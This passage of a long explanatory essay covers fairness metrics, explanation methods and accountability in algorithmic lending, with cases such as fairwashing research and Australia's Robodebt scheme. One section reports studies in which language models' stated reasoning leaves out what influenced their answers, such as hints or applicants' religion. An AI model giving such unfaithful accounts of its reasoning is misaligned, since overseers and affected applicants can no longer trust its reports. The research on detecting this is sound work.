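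Some answers to these questions could lead to a better algorithm. However, none of the three documents specifies which metric or threshold the lender should use, so an applicant who reads that the lender "assessed bias in line with ISO/IEC TR 24027" can't tell from this which gap the lender tried to close.

*Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a review of 183 publications, observes that technical requirements such as robustness can rely on established metrics, while human-centred ones also need ethical, legal and cultural judgement. Fairness has plenty of established metrics, but there is no technical reason to prefer one of them for every use.

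### When the law changes

A standard can leave the choice to the law, but the law may change while the algorithm stays the same. For decades, US credit regulations recognised an "effects test". A lending practice could be unlawful if it had a discriminatory effect that the lender couldn't justify, even if the discrimination was unintentional. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these regulations, removed the test, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination. Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, called the change an "open invitation" to discriminate by race (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*).

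The change matters most for personal loans, credit cards and some car finance, according to *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Mortgage lenders can still be liable for discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own rules. The new regulation took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments in one lawsuit against it will continue until January 2027. Two more organisations sued on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

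Employment rules may change too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

Suppose a US lender that makes personal loans held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate throughout 2026 and approved 80% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B. Until July, federal rules could have required it to justify that gap. Since then, it may have had to justify the gap only under state law, if at all, even though its certificate and approval rates had not changed.

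### Disclosing the choice

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt examined what standards bodies should do about such questions in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). If the bodies decide what fairness requires, they make a political choice through a technical process that tends to exclude the public. Writing down whatever consensus they can find instead leaves the hard questions to AI developers and gives everyone a false sense of safety.

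Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that the people who can legitimately decide in a particular setting have the information they need. For fairness, a standard could require a lender to disclose which metric it chose and why. The lender in the example might report that it chose equal opportunity and predictive parity, that its approval ratio was 0.625, and that it rejected a ratio of 0.8 because group B's precision would have fallen to 78% or less.

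This would be much better than a bare claim of conformity. A regulator could compare lenders, and a consumer group could dispute a particular reason instead of guessing what the lender had done. It is also realistic, because the drafters would only have to agree on what to report.

Disclosure alone does little to restrain a lender willing to defend a bad choice. Applicants may have no other lender, and most won't read the report. New York's publication requirement for hiring algorithms produced few published audits. A lender could also calculate every metric first and then write a principled defence of the one that made it look best.

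A standard could make such manipulation harder by requiring the lender to record its preferred metric before testing and to publish the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each group. With those eight numbers, anyone can calculate every rate in the example except calibration, which requires results for each score. Two of the numbers for each group are estimates, so the lender should also publish their range of uncertainty. These requirements wouldn't stop a lender from choosing badly, so disclosure works best alongside a legal minimum. Who should have the authority to set that minimum or choose the metric is a question about accountability.

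### Language models and decisions that nobody can count

All five criteria assume a decision or score that testers can compare with an outcome. When a language model makes the decision, testers can also change one detail and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues gave models real loan applications and randomly labelled the applicants as Black or white. Applicants labelled Black needed credit scores about 120 points higher than those labelled white to get the same approval rate. Telling the models to avoid bias removed most of the difference. This kind of test doesn't require repayment data, because the random labels have nothing to do with who would repay.

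A lender's chatbot may never approve or refuse a loan, but it could still harm an applicant who asks how much to borrow by giving her overly cautious advice. Testers would have no decision to count, so they have to choose what else to measure, and that choice can determine what they find. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues told language models to answer a broad multiple-choice exam as people of different sexes and backgrounds. The scores hardly changed, so an assessor who used only the exam would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found clearer signs of bias when models graded a user's answers, and pronounced bias when models gave advice on salary negotiations. In one pair of replies, OpenAI's o3 advised an experienced medical specialist to ask for $280,000 if the user was a woman and $400,000 if the user was a man. One pair is only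 an illustration, and developers have since replaced these models.

Fairness sometimes requires different answers for different groups. The US military draft, for example, applies only to men. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when to treat groups differently, and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

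A lending chatbot should give the same advice to two people who differ only in their names, but it may need to tell a borrower about to take maternity leave how the drop in income could affect her repayments. A standard could require the lender to write down which differences in advice it considers justified before it tests the chatbot, and then to check for other differences in the kinds of advice that applicants actually ask for.

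## Transparency and explanation as evidence people can use

A lender could publish its fairness metric and its error rates for every group without telling an applicant why it turned her down. Publishing those figures and explaining that decision are both called transparency. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what AI companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information could inform. Both have professional ties to Partnership on AI, which issues recommendations on disclosure, but their questions are the right place to start.

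### Four kinds of transparency

| Kind | In the loan example | Whom it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The application form mentions that an algorithm will score the applicant | Applicant | Whether the algorithm is any good |
| Documentation | The vendor describes the training data, tests and known weaknesses | Lender and regulator | Whether the description is true |
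| Explanation | The lender tells a refused applicant what counted against her | Applicant, and staff who review refusals | Whether the lender treats other people fairly |
| Outside examination | An assessor runs its own tests on the algorithm | Regulator, and indirectly applicants | The reasons for any one refusal |

Telling applicants that an algorithm is being used is easy, and they can hardly ask for an explanation without that notice. But notice only lets them ask questions and gives them no reason to trust the algorithm. Documentation can run to hundreds of pages and still cover only what the vendor chose to test. An outside examination lets someone else choose what to test, though the assessor depends on the company for access. A lender can provide a lot of one kind of transparency and none of another, so its claim to be "transparent" means little until it specifies which kind it means.

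### How software explains a refusal

Feature-attribution methods divide a score among the facts that produced it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600 and refuses an applicant who scores 585. She earns £24,000, has missed one payment and has two years of credit history. The lender's algorithm adds 5 points for every £1,000 of income and deducts 30 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than five years of history. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who earns £28,000, has missed no payments, has eight years of history and scores 635.

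The method has to account for the gap of 50 points. It starts with the reference applicant, switches one fact at a time to the refused applicant's, and records how far the score falls at each step. Switching the income always costs 20 points. Switching the missed payment costs 30 points if the credit history has already switched, and nothing if it hasn't. To avoid favouring one order, the method averages over all of them. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. There are six possible orders here, and the missed payment comes after the credit history in three of them, so its share is 15 points:

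| Fact | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Shapley share of the gap | Points gained by changing this fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £24,000 | £28,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 8 years | 15 | 30 |
| Total | | | 50 | 80 |

The Shapley shares add up to the gap. The gains from single changes add up to more, because they count the 30-point penalty twice.

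US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a US bank's proposal to choose the reasons with the largest Shapley shares. They point out that this can obscure an important fact. In the loan example, a notice with room for one reason would name income, although removing the missed payment would help the applicant more. If the missed payment is a mistake in her credit record, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

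The explanation also depends on the choice of reference applicant. Another approved applicant might earn only £22,000 but have no missed payments and a long history, and score 605. Compared with him, the refused applicant's income counts 10 points in her favour, so the reasons for her refusal become her payment record and length of history. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short of approval, not how she differs from an excellent borrower.

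Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision. "You would have been approved if your income were £3,000 higher" is true here, because £3,000 is worth 15 points. Software finds such statements by resubmitting the application with different changes, trying to find a small one that reverses the decision. The applicant gets something to aim for, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal its formula. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula alone does not adequately explain a credit score, and suggested that describing how different data would have changed the result might be adequate.

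An applicant who is told she would have been approved with a higher income may still be refused after a pay rise, because the lender may have raised its cut-off by then. There is also usually more than one true counterfactual. "You would have been approved if you had not missed a payment" is equally true, and the lender decides which one she hears.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates plausibility, whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable, from faithfulness, whether it reflects how the model reached its output. A third property, utility, is whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

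*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter to a refused loan applicant, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a set of attribution scores. The letter says the main reason was the length of the loan, reassures the applicant that their credit history helped, and recommends asking for a loan of about 18 months. It is clear and friendly, and matches the scores perfectly. But attribution scores alone don't establish that the lender would have approved an 18-month loan, and the letter can't reflect the model more accurately than the scores do.

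Faithfulness is harder to test than to define, because different tests can favor different explanations. One test replaces the fact named in the explanation with the reference applicant's and measures how much the score rises. Another inserts only the named fact into the reference applicant's data and measures how much the score falls. In the loan example, "missed payment" scores higher than "income" on the replacement test, by 30 points to 20. "Income" scores higher on the insertion test, by 20 points to 0, because a missed payment doesn't lower the score of someone with a long credit history.

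Shanklin and colleagues show that several established tests can contradict each other in this way. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so whoever picks a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. This seems right, so a reader learns little from an audit report that calls a lender's explanations "faithful" without naming the test.

### Explanations that hide unfairness

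A company can also produce unfaithful explanations on purpose. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title to mean creating the false impression that a model is fair. The researchers wrote a program that searches for a short list of rules matching a model's decisions as often as possible while treating two groups more equally than the model does. The company could then show the rules to an auditor as an explanation of the model.

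They tried this on a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model's rate of high-income predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found rules that agreed with 91% of the model's predictions but had a gap of 6 points. It did less well on ProPublica's COMPAS data, where its rules had a gap between races of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but agreed with only 75% of the predictions.

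A summary can agree with most of a lender's decisions and still greatly understate the gap between groups. Suppose the lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B. A summary that agrees with 90% of these decisions differs on 200 of them. If it shows 100 fewer approvals in group A and 100 more in group B, the gap appears to be 10 percentage points instead of 30.

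Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that these explanations also worked for people whose cases had played no part in creating them, and for other models trained on the same task. An auditor therefore can't expect to expose a misleading explanation by testing it on new applicants. On data about Taiwanese credit-card customers, the explanations showed half the models' actual unfairness while agreeing with over 90% of their predictions, but the original gaps between men and women were at most about 4 points, so there was little to hide. The COMPAS result is more worrying, because the original gaps ranged from 14 to 31 points and explanations that showed half those gaps still agreed with over 81% of predictions.

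According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later researchers proved that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor who has the lender's decisions and each applicant's group should therefore count each group's approvals directly.

A lender can mislead applicants with counterfactual explanations that are true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells Alice it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. The lender doesn't mention that it would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

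Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a provider withholding explanations. They generated counterfactuals for a model trained on census data and withheld any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the original case, the auditor could detect the withholding by repeating the procedure. When the provider claimed to change as few facts as possible, the first ten cases looked proper. The auditor had to check 100 cases to find eight in which a better explanation existed.

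Detection was even harder because the software searches partly at random. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the censored explanations changed fewer facts on average than the uncensored ones. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more hope in setting the procedure in advance than in catching offenders afterwards. A regulator could, for instance, specify how lenders must choose counterfactuals and require them to disclose any that involve a protected characteristic.

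Researchers have made some progress on detecting manipulated explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) introduces a measure called AXE, which consistently rated the correct explanation above manipulated ones when the researchers repeated a well-known attack. That test doesn't establish whether AXE would catch a lender that designed its explanations with AXE in mind.

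### Whether a language model gives its real reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems like an easier solution, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they relied on it. Their stated reasoning is still more faithful than that of models not trained to reason. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model can probably refuse a loan without much reasoning, so its stated reasoning may be less faithful in lending.

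In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications to find influences that the models don't mention. They changed one detail of an application, such as the applicant's religion, and recorded whether the decision changed and whether the model gave that detail as a reason. Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often if they suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often if they had a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In two otherwise identical applications, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

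These are small effects in older models, and changing one detail may have accidentally changed others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, which makes it easier to monitor but not necessarily fairer. The method is more useful than the figures, because an assessor can apply it to any model without trusting what the model writes about itself.

Some stated reasons are too vague to be either faithful or unfaithful. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) reports that language models audited on real US mortgage applications gave "Other" as a reason more often to applicants from neighbourhoods where minorities are the majority. Unlike "insufficient income", "Other" gives an applicant nothing to check against the facts. Instructing the models to avoid bias didn't solve the problem, and one model, Qwen, then gave these applicants fewer specific reasons and "Other"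 even more often.

### What the standards ask for

IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades transparency from level 0 (none) to level 5. It has separate grades for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal disputes. For users, a manual reaches level 1. At level 3, the system can explain what it has just done, and at level 4 it can answer questions about what it would do in a different situation. In lending, level 3 roughly corresponds to giving a reason for refusal, and level 4 to giving a counterfactual. The separate grades are an advantage because a lender can't make up for telling the public nothing by giving certifiers excellent documentation. But the standard leaves others to decide which level a given system needs.

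ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) is a taxonomy of information organisations might disclose about an AI system, including its context, models and data. A lender could use it to check what a vendor's documentation leaves out, and vendors that follow it should be easier to compare. The standard doesn't set a minimum amount to publish.

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closest to distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. Under its first three principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth is that the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. A scoring algorithm that followed it might return no score for someone whose whole credit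 history is abroad. A fairwashed explanation can easily satisfy the first two principles and fail the third, which is the hardest to check, and NIST doesn't prescribe a test for it.

### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of large AI models out of 100 for what they disclose about the resources they use, the models themselves and the models' effects. The third edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that a brief improvement had reversed:

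| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 40.7 | 95 (IBM) |

The lowest scorers in 2025, xAI and Midjourney, got 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The averages aren't strictly comparable across years, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time. Some of the decline is clear, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

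The index measures disclosure, not good conduct, so a company can earn points for honestly describing a bad practice. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

### Whether transparency produces trust

Explainability correlates only weakly with trust in AI, though companies often claim that transparency builds trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires.

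In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three quarters also saw a written explanation of it. People who read a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate. Exploratory analysis suggested that this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. A loan officer who reads a fluent justification for each refusal might similarly overrule fewer of the mistaken ones.

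Explanations don't reliably help people who rely on AI too little either. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. The AI's own accuracy was about 76%, so participants would probably have done much better by accepting its answers.

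More information can also reduce trust. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied students whose peers graded their work before an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the adjustment. Also showing them the original grades cancelled the explanation's benefit. A student who sees that the algorithm lowered her grade may have good grounds for suspicion, so the loss of trust needn't count as a failure.

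Some explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. On this evidence, "one missed payment in March" is a better explanation for a loan officer than "profile typical of borrowers who default", because she can look up the payment.

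### Whether disclosure distorts expert work

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that demanding that experts explain themselves to the public can damage the work people want to oversee. Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can follow. If they must justify themselves to everyone, they can invent reasons the public will accept, which is deception, or restrict themselves to actions the public will understand, which wastes their expertise. Nguyen doesn't conclude that experts should work in secret, because transparency also exposes corruption and bias, and the damage may be worth accepting.

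An experienced loan officer might see that a café with poor accounts is about to do well because a station is opening next door. If her form has boxes only for income, debts and missed payments, she may refuse the loan because a refusal is easier to defend. A vendor might likewise remove an accurate predictor from its algorithm because applicants would find it strange.

This is a real drawback, but lending is a poor field for excusing people from giving reasons. A loan officer's unexplained feeling about an applicant may come from expertise or prejudice, and she may not know which. The lender could ask her to justify unusual decisions to another experienced officer, and could publish how her approvals turn out and how they differ between groups. The public then wouldn't need to follow every judgement she makes.

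The Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012) argues more generally that openness is worth having only if people can find the information, understand it, assess it and use it. This fits Onora O'Neill's view that people need evidence they can judge for themselves. The report's argument answers part of Nguyen's objection, since different audiences can assess different things, but lay readers will still be unable to assess some expert reasons.

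### Evidence or volume

A disclosure, like a certificate, is evidence of fair treatment only to the extent that an unfair lender would have found it hard to obtain. Almost any lender can find an innocent-sounding counterfactual explanation for almost any refusal, so an applicant who receives one learns little about whether the lender is fair. A small gap in error rates between groups is much better evidence if an independent assessor chose the test cases and the lender had to publish the results whatever they were.

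Extra documentation helps people judge an algorithm only if it includes results that could have been unfavorable. A 300-page technical file may even make the algorithm harder to judge, because a regulator with a week to read it could miss the one table that shows a problem. A short report with the error rates, the number of refusals reversed after complaints, and the method for choosing explanations would probably be more useful.

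The refused applicant can't assess most of that, but she knows her own finances better than the lender does. The list of facts the lender used may be the most valuable thing it can show her, because she can see at once whether she missed a payment.

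## Accountability, redress and who decides what is acceptable

An applicant who sees that the lender wrongly counted a payment as missed still needs somebody to correct the record and reconsider her application. Accountability in ISO/IEC's sense of traceability would at most tell her who made the error. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability more fully, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a lender, the forum might be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman.

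Accountability matters most to trust when a system makes a mistake. A lender can't honestly promise that its algorithm will never wrongly refuse anyone, but it can promise to look for such mistakes and correct them. The prospect of a penalty gives it a reason to keep that promise. On Hardin's account of trust, a penalty for neglecting applicants makes their interests partly the lender's own.

### What redress takes

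A wrongly refused applicant needs notice that she can challenge the decision, reasons specific enough to dispute, a review by a person with the power to reverse the decision, and compensation for what the mistake cost her. Each depends on the ones before it. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people. 80 of them learn that they can object, 40 of those get reasons that reveal the mistake, 20 of those ask for a review, and the reviewer reverses 10 refusals. The other 90 people get no remedy, but the lender can truthfully report that it overturns half of the decisions it reviews.

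A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it will probably agree with the algorithm. She needs time, the authority to overrule it, and information it lacked, such as a bank statement showing that the payment arrived. A low reversal rate could mean that the algorithm is good or that reviewers are reluctant to overrule it. The lender could find out which by slipping some cases with known mistakes in among those they review.

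EU data-protection law gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result when a significant decision about them is fully automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A scoring agency is therefore not exempt just because a person at the lender formally makes the final decision.

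Compensation is often the hardest part of redress to get. If the applicant borrowed £5,000 elsewhere for a year at 30% interest instead of 10%, the mistake cost her about £1,000, and approving her original application now won't return that money.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed on almost all of these points. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the later inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019.

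The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software compared these figures with the earnings people had reported. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, or couldn't document the explanation, the scheme spread the annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated the benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this effectively assumed stable earnings all year. The assumption was particularly poor for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

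Suppose, with simplified figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A man works for half the year without claiming, then loses his job and claims for the other half:

| | Fortnights | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Correct benefit | Benefit recalculated from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
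| Out of work | 13 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$75 |

Averaging makes it look as though he earned A$850 above the limit in every fortnight he claimed, which would reduce his benefit by A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$5,525. He reported his earnings correctly and owes nothing, but to prove it he might need five-year-old payslips from an employer that has since closed.

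*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The committee found that the scheme also made people less willing to trust and engage with government services.

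Robodebt had forums that could pass judgement on it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme was running. But each ruling bound the department only in that person's case, so it could lose and keep averaging other people's incomes. Several regulators and oversight bodies also held inquiries without stopping the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog's extracts from the final report, highlights criticism of two of them, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's.

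In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Prime Minister Albanese, quotes the finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It also found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging before the scheme began. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission's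 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

Field points out in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that refunds didn't compensate people for the stress. The 2020 settlement included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, or about A$1,100 each if shared equally among 433,000 people. Individual officials faced milder consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left.

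### What today's standards would have caught

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework didn't exist when Robodebt began. If the department had conscientiously followed documents like these, it would probably have found some of the faults:

| Failure | What conformity would have prompted | How the failure could have survived |
|---|---|---|
| Averages misstated fortnightly earnings | Tests against real payslips | The department tests only whether the software averages correctly |
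| People with irregular work got false debts | An impact assessment | The department judges the harm acceptable |
| The tribunal kept rejecting averaging | Monitoring and corrective action | Managers treat each ruling as a single case |
| The debts had no legal basis | A review of legal requirements | The auditor accepts the department's view of the law |
| People had to disprove their debts | Nothing specific | The standards don't allocate the burden of proof |

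Testing averaging on a hundred files with complete payslips would have been enough to show how badly it worked. A security audit would have found none of these faults, because nobody attacked the system and the software did what officials wanted.

Better prediction wouldn't have solved the legal problem. If an improved algorithm had been right about 95% of the 433,000 people, more than 21,000 would still have received false debts, and the government would still have been acting unfairly by making them all prove their innocence. The burden of proof rests on whoever claims a debt, which protects people from mistakes that no one has detected yet, including those the testers missed.

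### Who sits on the committees

The Australian government decided for itself how many false debts it would tolerate. Standards can shift such decisions to committees. The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce a high-risk system's risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. *Role of Standards* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, points out that a standard may describe how to measure a risk without setting a limit, so compliance doesn't show that anyone has managed the risk acceptably. NTIA concludes that separate legal requirements are needed.

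Even the definitions in a standard can affect whose interests count. An expert who worked on both the international and the European AI standards said that ISO/IEC's definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The expert was speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, for its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025). The European Commission later ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirements, partly because its definition of risk differs from the Act's. By then, the argument over whether to use it had delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

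CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and identified 143 people who appeared to be members:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

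The Commission put the total number of experts at more than 200, so the list is incomplete, and consultants may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their membership. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a different survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That survey's results are on a platform that outsiders can't access.

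The two counts may conflict less than they seem. Corporate Europe Observatory reaches its 55% majority by counting consultancies together with companies. If all 24 consultants had called themselves independent, companies would have 38% and everybody else 62%. Which count is more informative depends on who pays the consultants, and they don't have to declare that publicly.

Headcounts also don't show who has power. National standards bodies can vote, but the organisations the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment cannot. Corporate Europe Observatory found two people from civil society among the 89 members of Britain's national AI committee. A multinational can join several countries' committees. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". This is one person's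 account, but a former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC described similar behaviour.

### The price of taking part and the right to read

A large company can pay an employee to follow the drafting for years. Experts usually cover their own travel, and one from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. At a hearing summarised by EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum pointed to financial barriers for civil society organisations and accessibility barriers for disabled people. According to the Commission, the EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, but this has to cover all their work on standards, not just AI.

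Standards can be expensive to read. NTIA found that 11 ISO/IEC and IEEE standards cited in a consultation on AI accountability cost over $1,700 in total. Someone refused a loan might therefore have to pay to check what her lender's certificate means.

European law has become more favourable to people seeking access to standards. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, in a case brought by two non-profit organisations seeking standards on toys and nickel, it held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure. *CEN and CENELEC’s response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) accepts the idea of free reading access but defends the organisations' copyright, because selling standards helps pay for writing them.

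The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. It says the right of access begins only when the Official Journal cites a standard, because the standard has no legal effect before then. On this reasoning, people should now be able to read EN 18286, but not the drafts on risk management or data, or the minutes that would show who argued for what. The Ombudsman noted in a letter that the court didn't decide whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

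Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman about all this. In the decision of 25 November, described in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The decision seems fair on the law, but people can read a finished standard without learning which objections the committee rejected.

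### When a government edits the framework

Political influence on NIST's framework has been more direct. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The outcome that prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce managing AI risks is an obvious candidate for removal. Another, on documenting AI's environmental impact, may also be at risk. The instruction doesn't mention harmful bias, whose management the framework lists as a characteristic of trustworthy AI.

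Once NIST publishes its revision, a lender that claims to follow the framework should say which version it follows, because the new version might cover less.

An elected government arguably has a better claim than a committee of engineers to decide disputed questions of value. But it can remove protections from voluntary guidance without a vote in the legislature. An ISO standard is harder for one government to change, because two thirds of the participating members have to approve a new text. The same rule makes it harder to strengthen a standard that is too weak.

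### Acceptable to whom?

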